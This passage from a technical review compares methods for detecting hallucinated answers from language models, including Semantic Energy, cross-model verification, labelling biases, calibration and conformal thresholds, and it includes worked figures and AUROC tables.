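$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z\big(x^{(i)}_t\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and a higher $U$ means more risk. If ten answers all agree and their average logit is 20, the score is −20. If only six of them are in the cluster, it is −12. The score combines agreement with the size of the logits, so it can differ between two questions even when all the answers to each agree.

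| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

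Semantic Energy raised the overall AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over semantic entropy. When all answers agree, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic Energy reached 0.59 to 0.67 in those cases. This signal is real but weak, since at an AUROC of 0.62, a stable wrong answer gets a safer score than a stable correct one in 38% of comparisons.

The experiment does not show that the logits themselves are responsible, because semantic entropy was the only rival score. An answer's ordinary token probabilities also vary when all its samples agree. In Tan and colleagues' tests on other models, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors. This suggests that logits may add information, but nobody has compared logits and average token probability on the same answers.

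The method also has a theoretical weakness, because training does not directly tie the level of the logits to knowledge. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the loss leaves the scale of the logits undetermined, and attribute the signal to side effects of how developers initialise and regularise models. The strength of the signal could therefore vary between models. The method needs raw logits, which rules out most closed models.

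### Checking with a second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Simhi and colleagues found a similarly small overlap in errors that models made despite knowing the answer, with two models sharing 9% to 16% of the cases found in either.

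Tan and colleagues use this in a detector that needs one pass through the second model, the verifier, and no extra samples. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier turns the verifier's hidden state at the last token into an error score. Another classifier does the same for the first model's hidden state. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with the weight chosen on labelled validation data.

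On self-consistent errors, the classifier for the first model alone had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding the verifier raised this to 0.81 to 0.93. When the training and test questions came from different datasets, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.79 without the verifier and 0.79 to 0.88 with it. Asking the first model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 and was better than semantic entropy in seven of eight cases.

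The next table shows how the AUROC for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ varied with the verifier. The first model's own states gave 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's states alone | Both models' states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The large verifiers did nearly as well alone as in combination, and for Qwen2.5-72B the best weight on the first model was zero. Much of their benefit probably comes from containing more knowledge, and someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model could also ask it the question directly. The small verifiers are better evidence that using a different model helps in itself. Combining either one with the first model improved results, even though neither verifier alone did better than the first model alone, but the gains were only 0.01 to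 0.02.

*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled examples. It samples several models, groups all the answers into shared clusters, and adds the models' average semantic entropy to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's distribution over the clusters and the mean distribution. If two models each give a single answer every time but contradict each other, the entropy term is 0 and the divergence term is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A stable error by one model can therefore be detected as long as the other model does not share it.

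Adding the terms discards a distinction that could help with open questions. If both models split their answers evenly between the same two meanings, the entropy term is 0.69 and the divergence term is 0, which gives the same total as two models that flatly contradict each other. Sun and colleagues describe high entropy with low divergence as a sign that several reasonable answers exist, which suggests reporting the terms separately. But models that lack the same knowledge could also produce this pattern, and the paper does not measure how often either explanation is right.

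On 200 TriviaQA questions, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.683 with two models, compared with 0.670 for their average semantic entropy. With three models, the figures were 0.772 and 0.687. The combined score did not lead to higher accuracy than semantic entropy when Sun and colleagues discarded the 20% of answers with the highest risk. With two models, accuracy on the remaining answers was 59.3% using the combined score and 62.5% using semantic entropy. With three, it was 39.4% using either score. Adding the third model also cut accuracy on all the questions from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the AUROCs for two and three models were measured on quite different sets of errors.

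Agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is true either. If every model gives the same wrong answer every time, the combined score is exactly 0, the value for perfect certainty. Models that learned a common misconception from similar training data could fail this way, and adding more of them would not reveal the error.

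## Accuracy on other benchmarks and under better labels

A detector's AUROC depends on the labels that mark test answers as right or wrong, so labeling errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is. The Wasserstein scores had their largest leads on CoQA and SQuAD, where Ding and colleagues labeled answers by word overlap.

### How answers get their labels

The cheapest labels come from word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Suppose that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$. Precision is $\ell/n$, recall is $\ell/m$, and the usual score is their harmonic mean:

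$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

A common rule counts an answer as correct if this score is at least 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists Kuhn and colleagues and Chen and colleagues among those who used it.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that fails. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its 12 words matches the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. When the reference is one word, any answer longer than three words scores below 0.5.

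The rule can also pass a wrong answer, such as "23 episodes", which scores exactly 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". It ignores synonyms too, so if the question is what a topographic map shows, the answer "elevation" scores 0 when the reference is "relief".

These failures have a large combined effect when a model writes full sentences. On NQ-Open, Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE-L with a more lenient cut-off of 0.3 counted 7.8% of a Mistral model's answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini, judging the same answers against the same references, counted 39.0% as correct.

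A judging model of this kind can recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes. Researchers usually check it against human judgements, although people are slow and do not always agree. Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers. The labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as judge and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed best with the human ones. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires the whole reference to appear in the answer. Recall does not penalise length, so it would pass the sentence about Jane Austen, but also an answer that listed 1811, 1812 and 1813.

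Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers, deliberately including cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Each method flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Because the sample deliberately included disagreements, these figures are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary answers. An appendix describes all 200 cases as disagreements, which cannot be right. Exactly one method would then have flagged each wrong answer, so the two detection rates would add up to 100%.

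### Label errors that favour a detector

Random labelling errors do little harm to a comparison. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, a share $b$ of those labelled wrong are really correct, and the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. A true AUROC of $A$ then becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\big(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If $A$ is 0.80 and both shares are 10%, the measured AUROC is 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the detectors stays the same.

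The order can change if something affects both the labels and the scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. If the labelling rule rejects every long answer as well as every incorrect one, it accepts only the short correct answers, a quarter of the total. Two-thirds of the rejected answers are long, so a detector that flags long answers ranks a rejected answer above an accepted one two-thirds of the time and ties otherwise. This gives it an AUROC of 0.83, although its AUROC under correct labels would be 0.5.

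Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC systematically, and show that length has this effect in practice. They tested eight uncertainty scores with seven labelling rules, four datasets and four models. Changing only the labelling rule changed the ranking of the scores. Counting tokens or characters was competitive under labels based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when AlignScore or the Qwen judge supplied the labels.

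A judge can also share a bias with a detector, especially if the same model does both jobs. This is less of a concern for AvgWD and EigenWD, which do not use a model's verdict. But Santilli and colleagues validated judges only on question answering, and they recommend comparing judges with human labels again for each new task. Their results therefore do not establish the accuracy of the GPT-4o labels that Ding and colleagues used for news summaries.

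### How much accuracy disappears

Janiak and colleagues tested existing detectors on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with about 3,600 to 4,150 questions from each. They removed the passages from SQuAD, so the models had to answer from memory. For each question, they took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and labelled it separately with ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. For scores that needed several answers, they sampled ten more at a temperature of 1.

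The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no example answers.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge's labels | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
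| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The length of a single answer beat every detector on both models under ROUGE-L labels. Under the judge's labels, semantic entropy beat answer length by 0.12 on Llama and 0.07 on Mistral.

The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower value; as a share of the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. On Llama, however, three of the four detectors in the table did slightly or clearly better under the judge's labels. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, which may mean that the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing the labels. That would make the weaker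 scores look better than they are.

The reversal between EigenScore and semantic entropy matters most for the Wasserstein results. EigenScore led semantic entropy by 0.012 and 0.035 under ROUGE-L labels but trailed it by 0.074 and 0.056 under the judge's labels. EigenScore also correlated more strongly with answer length, at 0.83 to 0.89 compared with 0.44 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. AvgWD's typical lead over its baselines is no larger than the lead EigenScore lost. Whether AvgWD and EigenWD also rise with answer length is unknown, but it could be tested by measuring the correlation and adding a length baseline.

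Shorter answers reduce the problem. When the prompt included five questions with brief answers, EigenScore's average fell by only about 0.015 on Llama and 0.066 on Mistral between the two kinds of label. If Ding and colleagues' models gave equally brief answers on CoQA and SQuAD, overlap labels may not have distorted those results much. Nguyen and colleagues' science results for radial dispersion also depend on overlap labels.

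Length can also be a genuine sign of error. With the brief examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of the ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that makes an early mistake then elaborates on it. A detector whose AUROC is only 0.02 higher than that of answer length hardly justifies drawing ten samples.

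### Forty-six scores on four tasks

In May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues asked whether uncertainty scores detect fabrication in particular, not just any wrong answer. They tested 46 scores on Mistral-7B and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using four tasks:

- RAGTruth checks whether a response contains anything its source text does not support.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short questions about facts in Wikipedia.
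- LongWiki asks for long answers, which a language model splits into separate claims and checks against Wikipedia passages.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things. A response fails if it accepts that they exist.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the labels for the last three. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models. Sequence probability is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. Claim-conditioned probability accounts for whether the other tokens the model might have chosen would change the meaning of the claim. Eccentricity measures how far sampled answers spread out when an entailment model links those that do not contradict each other.

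| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
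| Lexical similarity | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Scores based on disagreement between samples worked on short factual questions, the kind of task researchers usually test them on. On RAGTruth, all five in the table did worse than chance, possibly because it mixes summaries, answers and descriptions of data, which may differ in how often they contain errors and how much their samples vary. Lexical similarity did worst on RAGTruth, although it was the strongest baseline against the Wasserstein scores on two of Ding and colleagues' five models.

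Agnimo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is informative only under some conditions and that no score is a universal detector. They compared rankings of the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the model fixed, the average agreement between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so the ranking on one task barely predicts the ranking on another. With the task fixed, agreement between models was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but about 0.3 on the other two tasks. The scores that came closest to combining a high average with a steady rank were claim-conditioned probability and one that multiplies sequence probability by the disagreement between samples.

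On RAGTruth, which people labeled, length was partly a real signal of fabrication. The share of Llama-2-13B's responses containing a fabrication rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A longer text has more places for an error. If each sentence had a 5% chance of containing one, the risk would be 10% for two sentences and 40% for ten. Within each fifth, the number of tokens had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still detected fabrications in every fifth of Mistral's responses, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but were near or below chance on both Llama models.

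Changing the judge made little difference to how the scores compared. A Qwen judge found fewer errors in the long answers than the Llama judge did, but it ranked the answers in much the same order.

The definition of an error matters more for LongWiki. The benchmark scores each answer by the harmonic mean of the share of its claims that the passages support and the number of supported claims divided by 32. Agnimo and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it scored below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error. A low AUROC on this task can partly reflect a failure to detect short answers rather than fabricated ones.

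### Sampling, token probabilities and judges

A language model can label answers using a reference answer, or act as a detector that works without one. Bouchard and Chauhan compared language-model detectors with scores based on sampled answers and token probabilities. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and, for each question, drew one answer and 15 further samples from each model, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Four of the benchmarks have numerical or multiple-choice answers, which a program can check without measuring word overlap.

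The table shows results for Gemini. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in identifying correct answers. Each of the first three columns shows the best score of its kind. The ensemble is a weighted average with weights tuned on labelled answers.

| Benchmark | Sampled answers | Token probabilities | Judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
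| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The judges did worst on all six. On SVAMP, Gemini was right 70% of the time, so accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 0.82, above the best judge's 0.60. That judge's AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, while discrete semantic entropy reached 0.88.

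Bouchard and Chauhan warn that newer models may make better judges, and the two models they used are several generations old. Their comparison is good evidence that sampling beat self-checking in those models, but weak evidence about current ones.

The ensemble beat the best sampling score only on GSM8K, tied with it twice and lost three times. It was still the safer choice, because nobody knows beforehand which single score will be best. For example, the paper's cosine-similarity score, a close relative of radial dispersion, did very well on AI2-ARC but was near the bottom on PopQA.

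### Newer models, long answers and agents

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, six open and four commercial, the newest being GPT-4.1. Each model gave 500 answers on each of eight sets of short questions, and GPT-4.1-nano labelled the answers. The paper's detector needs only one answer. It takes the average and the highest token entropy in that answer, converts each to its percentile among token entropies from a reference set of answers, and takes the square root of the product of the two percentiles.

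Across the 80 combinations of model and question set, this detector had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, where the best average was 6.16. Its differences from semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and EigenScore were not statistically significant. The researchers built the reference set from the same answers they tested on, which could favour their method slightly.

Plain length-normalised entropy has no such advantage, and it also did well. On Llama-3-8B, its AUROC averaged 0.66 over the eight sets, against 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for kernel language entropy. On GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 0.67, 0.58 and 0.64, in the same order, and semantic entropy trailed the single-answer score on all eight sets. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on scatter among sampled answers, including EigenWD, which Ding and colleagues tested on two closed models, one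 of them GPT-4o-mini.

None of these five comparisons includes AvgWD, EigenWD or the Radial Dispersion Score. The most similar methods they include are EigenScore, lexical similarity and cosine similarity, and those results show how far a score's rank can move when the labels or the task change. Ghinassi and colleagues' tests on audio and images come closer to an outside check of radial dispersion, but they used a different distance.

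Researchers have tested Wasserstein scores for sampled text on open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-chat, mostly using short questions, mathematics problems and news summaries. Studies of related distances have included newer models, with He and colleagues testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Ghinassi and colleagues testing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But neither study used transport between token vectors, so neither shows how well that method would perform on the strongest models of 2026.

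Long answers are harder. On LongWiki, the three models made an average of 19 to 39 claims per answer, and the passages supported only 27% to 42% of them. The best scores averaged an AUROC of about 0.65. One number for a whole answer cannot show which claims are false, so a Wasserstein distance would be more promising if applied claim by claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did with semantic entropy.

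None of the five comparisons covers agents, which carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files and running commands. Two runs could take different routes to the same correct result, and a distance between their transcripts would raise the risk score. Comparing the final results would avoid this, much as He and colleagues compare the outputs of programs instead of their code. It would still require several complete runs of the task, each in its own copy of the files so that one run could not affect another.

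## Calibration and thresholds

Anyone who uses a detector must decide which answers to release and which to check. This requires a threshold or, better, an estimate of the probability that an answer is false. A Wasserstein distance does not provide either by itself, and neither does AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank the answers.

### A distance has no natural scale

A Wasserstein distance takes its units from the ground cost. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's but otherwise arranged the same way, every W1 and W2 doubles. Changing the encoder or the ground cost also changes the scale. For example, the ℓ1 distance between two vectors with 384 coordinates can be 1 to 19.6 times the straight-line distance. A higher temperature tends to push answers further apart without changing the model's knowledge. Changing one token also affects the distance less in a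 long answer than in a short one.

Onyshchuk and colleagues compare attention distributions using W1 measured in token positions, so the scale depends on the length of the source. If all the attention falls on the last token, the W1 distance from uniform attention is 4.5 for a ten-token source and 19.5 for a forty-token source.

EigenWD has no units, but its values are no easier to interpret. With ten answers and $p = 0.1$, its upper bound is $10^{9.5}$, or about 3.2 billion. The low end of the range depends on $\alpha$, the small constant on the matrix's diagonal. Ten identical answers score about 4.1 million if $\alpha$ is 0.001 and about 29,000 if it is 0.000001. Ding and colleagues say only that $\alpha$ is small, so a raw threshold from one implementation may be useless in another.

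Halperin concludes that "a single, fixed threshold" is "not feasible" for his score. A threshold of 0.25, for example, would flag the factual Hubble prompt in his first experiment and miss the forced fabrication in his second.

### What an AUROC of 0.74 means in practice

EigenWD's average AUROC on the three Llama models was about 0.74. If the scores of correct answers and fabrications follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this AUROC puts their averages 0.91 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 10% of correct answers would then catch about 36% of fabrications, because it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average for correct answers and 0.37 above the average for fabrications.

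How many of the flags are right depends on how common fabrications are. The table applies this threshold to 10,000 answers.

| Share of answers fabricated | Fabrications flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 990 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 355 | 900 | 28% |
| 30% | 1,065 | 700 | 60% |
| 50% | 1,775 | 500 | 78% |

If 10% of answers are fabrications, about 28% of the answers the detector flags are fabrications. It misses 645 fabrications, so 7.4% of the answers it passes are false, compared with 10% of all answers. A lower threshold could catch 90% of fabrications, but it would also flag 64% of correct answers.

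A much better detector would still raise many false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 for semantic entropy in some of its tests, with 76% to 87% of fabrications caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. The bell-curve assumption gives 76% to 84% for those AUROCs, so it is a reasonable approximation here. If a detector caught 80% of fabrications at that false-alarm rate, and 10% of answers were fabricated, 47% of its flags would be correct.

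### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

The most direct way to turn a score into a probability is to collect answers that people have marked as true or false and fit a curve to them. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{risk}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ gives the exact risk that an answer is false when the scores of correct and fabricated answers follow two bell curves with equal spread. In the example with 10% fabrications, if $s$ counts standard deviations above the average for correct answers, $a$ is 0.91 and $b$ is −2.61. An answer at the threshold has a 19% risk of being false. Even with perfect calibration, this detector would almost never rate an answer as more likely false than true, because the risk reaches 50% only at 2.87 standard deviations, a score that just 2.5% of fabrications exceed.

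It would make sense to take the logarithm of EigenWD scores before fitting the calibration curve. On the raw scale, the gap between 4 million and 12 million is tiny compared with a score of 820 million, so the curve would map the two lower scores to nearly the same value.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, averaging neighbouring outcomes wherever the data would otherwise fall, and assumes no other shape. Suppose six answers, in order of increasing score, are true, true, false, true, false and false. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the six estimated risks of being false are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Six labels are too few to justify the estimates of 0 and 1, which imply certainty about the next answer.

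Platt scaling and isotonic regression do little to improve a weak detector's ranking of answers. A rising Platt curve leaves their order unchanged, and isotonic regression only creates ties. Both methods also carry over any mistakes in the labels.

### Why a p-value is not a probability of error

A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed under some assumption, for example that the answer is correct. Villani and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test, checking whether an answer's token entropies fit the distribution found in answers without fabrications. They note that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, can do poorly on short answers because these contain too few tokens.

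A p-value can be computed from a distance in the same way, by counting how many known correct answers score at least as high as the new one. But the p-value does not account for how common fabrications are. In the bell-curve example, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a 38% chance that the answer is a fabrication if 10% of answers are fabrications, and a 5% chance if 1% are.

P-values from the bootstrap and permutation tests described earlier are even further from being a probability of error, because those tests do not use known correct answers.

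### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled correct answers and is willing to reject 10% of correct answers. The threshold is the 90th smallest of those answers' scores. If a new correct answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it lands at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

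The procedure uses only ranks, so it would work for AvgWD or EigenWD without any change of units. Its key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. A new kind of question can break this assumption, as can a change to the model, encoder, layer or temperature after the developer has set the threshold.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed fabrications. Even random scores would satisfy it, with a threshold that accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of fabrications. In the bell-curve example, the conformal threshold flags 10% of correct answers and misses 64% of fabrications. A developer could instead set the threshold using labelled fabrications, which would guarantee a detection rate but would not limit false alarms. Either guarantee is an average over questions, so it may fail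 on a difficult subgroup.

### Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy

In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi apply a conformal threshold to a modified semantic entropy. Their method, ACSE, samples ten answers and divides the entropy of its overlapping clusters by the maximum to get a score $u$ between 0 and 1. It then raises the score if the clusters look unreliable, for example because the largest one is small or loosely packed:

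$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1+(\lambda-1)u}, \qquad 1 \le \lambda \le 2$$

The adjustment multiplies the odds $u/(1-u)$ by $\lambda$, where $u$ is the original score. In the paper's example, a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten answers and Canberra in the other. The original score of 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.58, so the system would return Sydney. A $\lambda$ of about 1.33 raises the score to 0.62, and the system declines to answer. If all ten answers had been Sydney, $u$ would have been 0, which no value of $\lambda$ could have raised, and ACSE would have accepted the error.

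With Mistral-7B, ACSE had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 on five datasets, while semantic entropy had 0.69 to 0.75. With Llama-3-8B, ACSE had a smaller lead over kernel language entropy, with 0.872 against 0.851 on TriviaQA and 0.807 against 0.798 on conversation summaries. The labels could favour ACSE, because Karimi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to the reference answer's.

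The next table shows the results of the conformal rule, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance the user chooses. The last column gives the model's overall accuracy, as implied by the other three columns.

| $\alpha$ | Correct answers accepted | All answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% | 55% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% | 75% |
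| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% | 88% |

These figures cannot all describe one model on one set of questions, because the model's accuracy on those questions does not depend on $\alpha$. Under the published rule, a larger $\alpha$ lowers the threshold, so the system should accept fewer answers, yet it accepted more. The error rates stay just below $\alpha$, as they would if $\alpha$ limited errors among accepted answers. The abstract states such a limit, but the theorem proves only that the system accepts at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of correct answers. The AUROCs do not depend on this rule, but the acceptance and error rates need checking before anyone relies on them.

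### Measured calibration errors

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by their predicted risk of being false, find the gap between the predicted risk and the actual share of false answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector gives each of 80 answers a 10% risk and each of 20 answers a 50% risk. If 16 of the first group and 10 of the second are false, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.08.

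Neither Ding and colleagues nor Halperin report a calibration error, and there appears to be no published one for AvgWD or EigenWD.

Published values for semantic entropy vary. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.083, but only after Cherif reversed its scores, because it had rated correct answers as riskier than fabrications. Two other detectors had the same fault, and someone without labeled answers would not have known to reverse the scores.

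Karimi and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 to 0.17 for semantic entropy and 0.03 to 0.06 for ACSE, depending on $\alpha$. The error for semantic entropy is surprisingly large because they had already applied isotonic regression, which should remove most of the gap between confidence and accuracy when fitted to similar questions. The dependence on $\alpha$ is also odd unless they measured only accepted answers.

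A detector with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. For example, assigning every answer the average risk gives an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The best AUROC in Cherif's tests was 0.688, which came from asking the model to evaluate its own answer, not from semantic entropy.

Agnimo and colleagues use rank-calibration error, which suits scores that are not probabilities. It measures how consistently the expected quality of answers falls as the score rises. The metric can compare a distance and an entropy fairly, but it doesn't give the user a probability of error.

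### Thresholds on new questions and models

A threshold can fail on new data even if AUROC stays the same. Suppose a new task raises all scores by half a standard deviation, perhaps because its answers vary more in wording. In the bell-curve example, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 22%, while the AUROC stays at 0.74. If the scores fall by the same amount instead, the AUROC is again unchanged, but the detector catches only 19% of fabrications.

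*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tests 19 uncertainty methods by choosing a threshold that reaches a target on labelled data, then checking whether the same threshold still reaches that target on data that differ to varying degrees. Ding and colleagues did not run such a test on their Wasserstein scores, so it is unknown whether an AvgWD threshold set on CoQA would work on SQuAD.

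Calibration can make confidence scores worse when the task changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence scores on some languages or subjects and tested them on others. One version, based on token probabilities, had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems. Another version did better, with the lowest average ECE among methods that need only one answer. The paper notes that its method's statistical guarantee does not hold under such shifts.

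A change in the fabrication rate is easier to handle. In Cherif's tests, this rate varied 37-fold between subjects. If correct and false answers each keep the same score distribution, the developer only has to change $b$ in the Platt curve, by the difference in log-odds between the old and new rates. Moving from 10% to 30% fabrications adds 1.35 to $b$, which raises the risk at the example's threshold from 19% to 48%. The developer needs to estimate the new rate, but this takes fewer labels than fitting a new curve.

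Halperin recommends collecting labelled examples for each field of use. For future work, he proposes an alternative that would need no large labelled set. A system would rewrite each prompt to make it more constrained or more open, then compare the original's score with the variants' scores.

### Combining scores by transport

Transport can also combine several uncertainty scores without labels. Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, do this in five steps:

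1. Calculate several scores for each answer in a calibration set and treat them as the coordinates of a point.
2. Rescale each score so that none dominates because of its units.
3. Choose the same number of reference points from a simple distribution that treats every coordinate alike.
4. Find a smoothed transport plan from the answers' points to the reference points.
5. Map a new answer to a weighted average of the reference points. The combined score is the distance of that average from zero.

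With one score, transport would leave the ranking essentially unchanged, because it matches points on a line in order. With several scores, the transport plan determines how far a high value on one offsets a low value on another. The researchers also add artificial points with scores up to five times the calibration maximum. Without these points, the averaging would pull very unusual answers towards the middle and make them look ordinary.

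The evaluation covered three language models and three tasks: trivia, multiple-choice questions and German-to-English translation. It used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much quality improves when a system discards its riskiest outputs. The ratio is 1 for perfect ordering and 0 for random rejection. The combination averaged 0.594, compared with 0.584 for its best component and 0.447 for semantic entropy.

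All of that gain over the best component came from translation, where the combination led by 0.025 to 0.036. On the other two tasks, the combination averaged 0.579 and the best component 0.580. Combining scores may mainly help by protecting against the choice of a bad one. When the researchers combined four scores to detect misclassified images, the worst score had an average AUROC of 0.639, the best 0.882 and the combination 0.880.

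The text experiment did not include a Wasserstein distance between answers among its components, so it does not show whether AvgWD would add anything. Kotelevskii and colleagues call their method a label-free calibration layer, but it outputs a rank, and converting that rank into a probability of error would still require labelled answers. The method also assumes that higher values of every score mean more uncertainty. If one score ran in the opposite direction, as semantic entropy did in Cherif's tests, the method could not detect this because it uses no labels.

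## Computing cost and cheaper approximations

A detector that compares sampled answers has to generate them, turn them into vectors or entailment judgements, and compute a score. For short answers, generation takes most of the time, even when the score requires optimal transport. Generating fewer answers therefore saves the most time, while speeding up the transport calculation helps mainly with long answers.

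### Where the time goes

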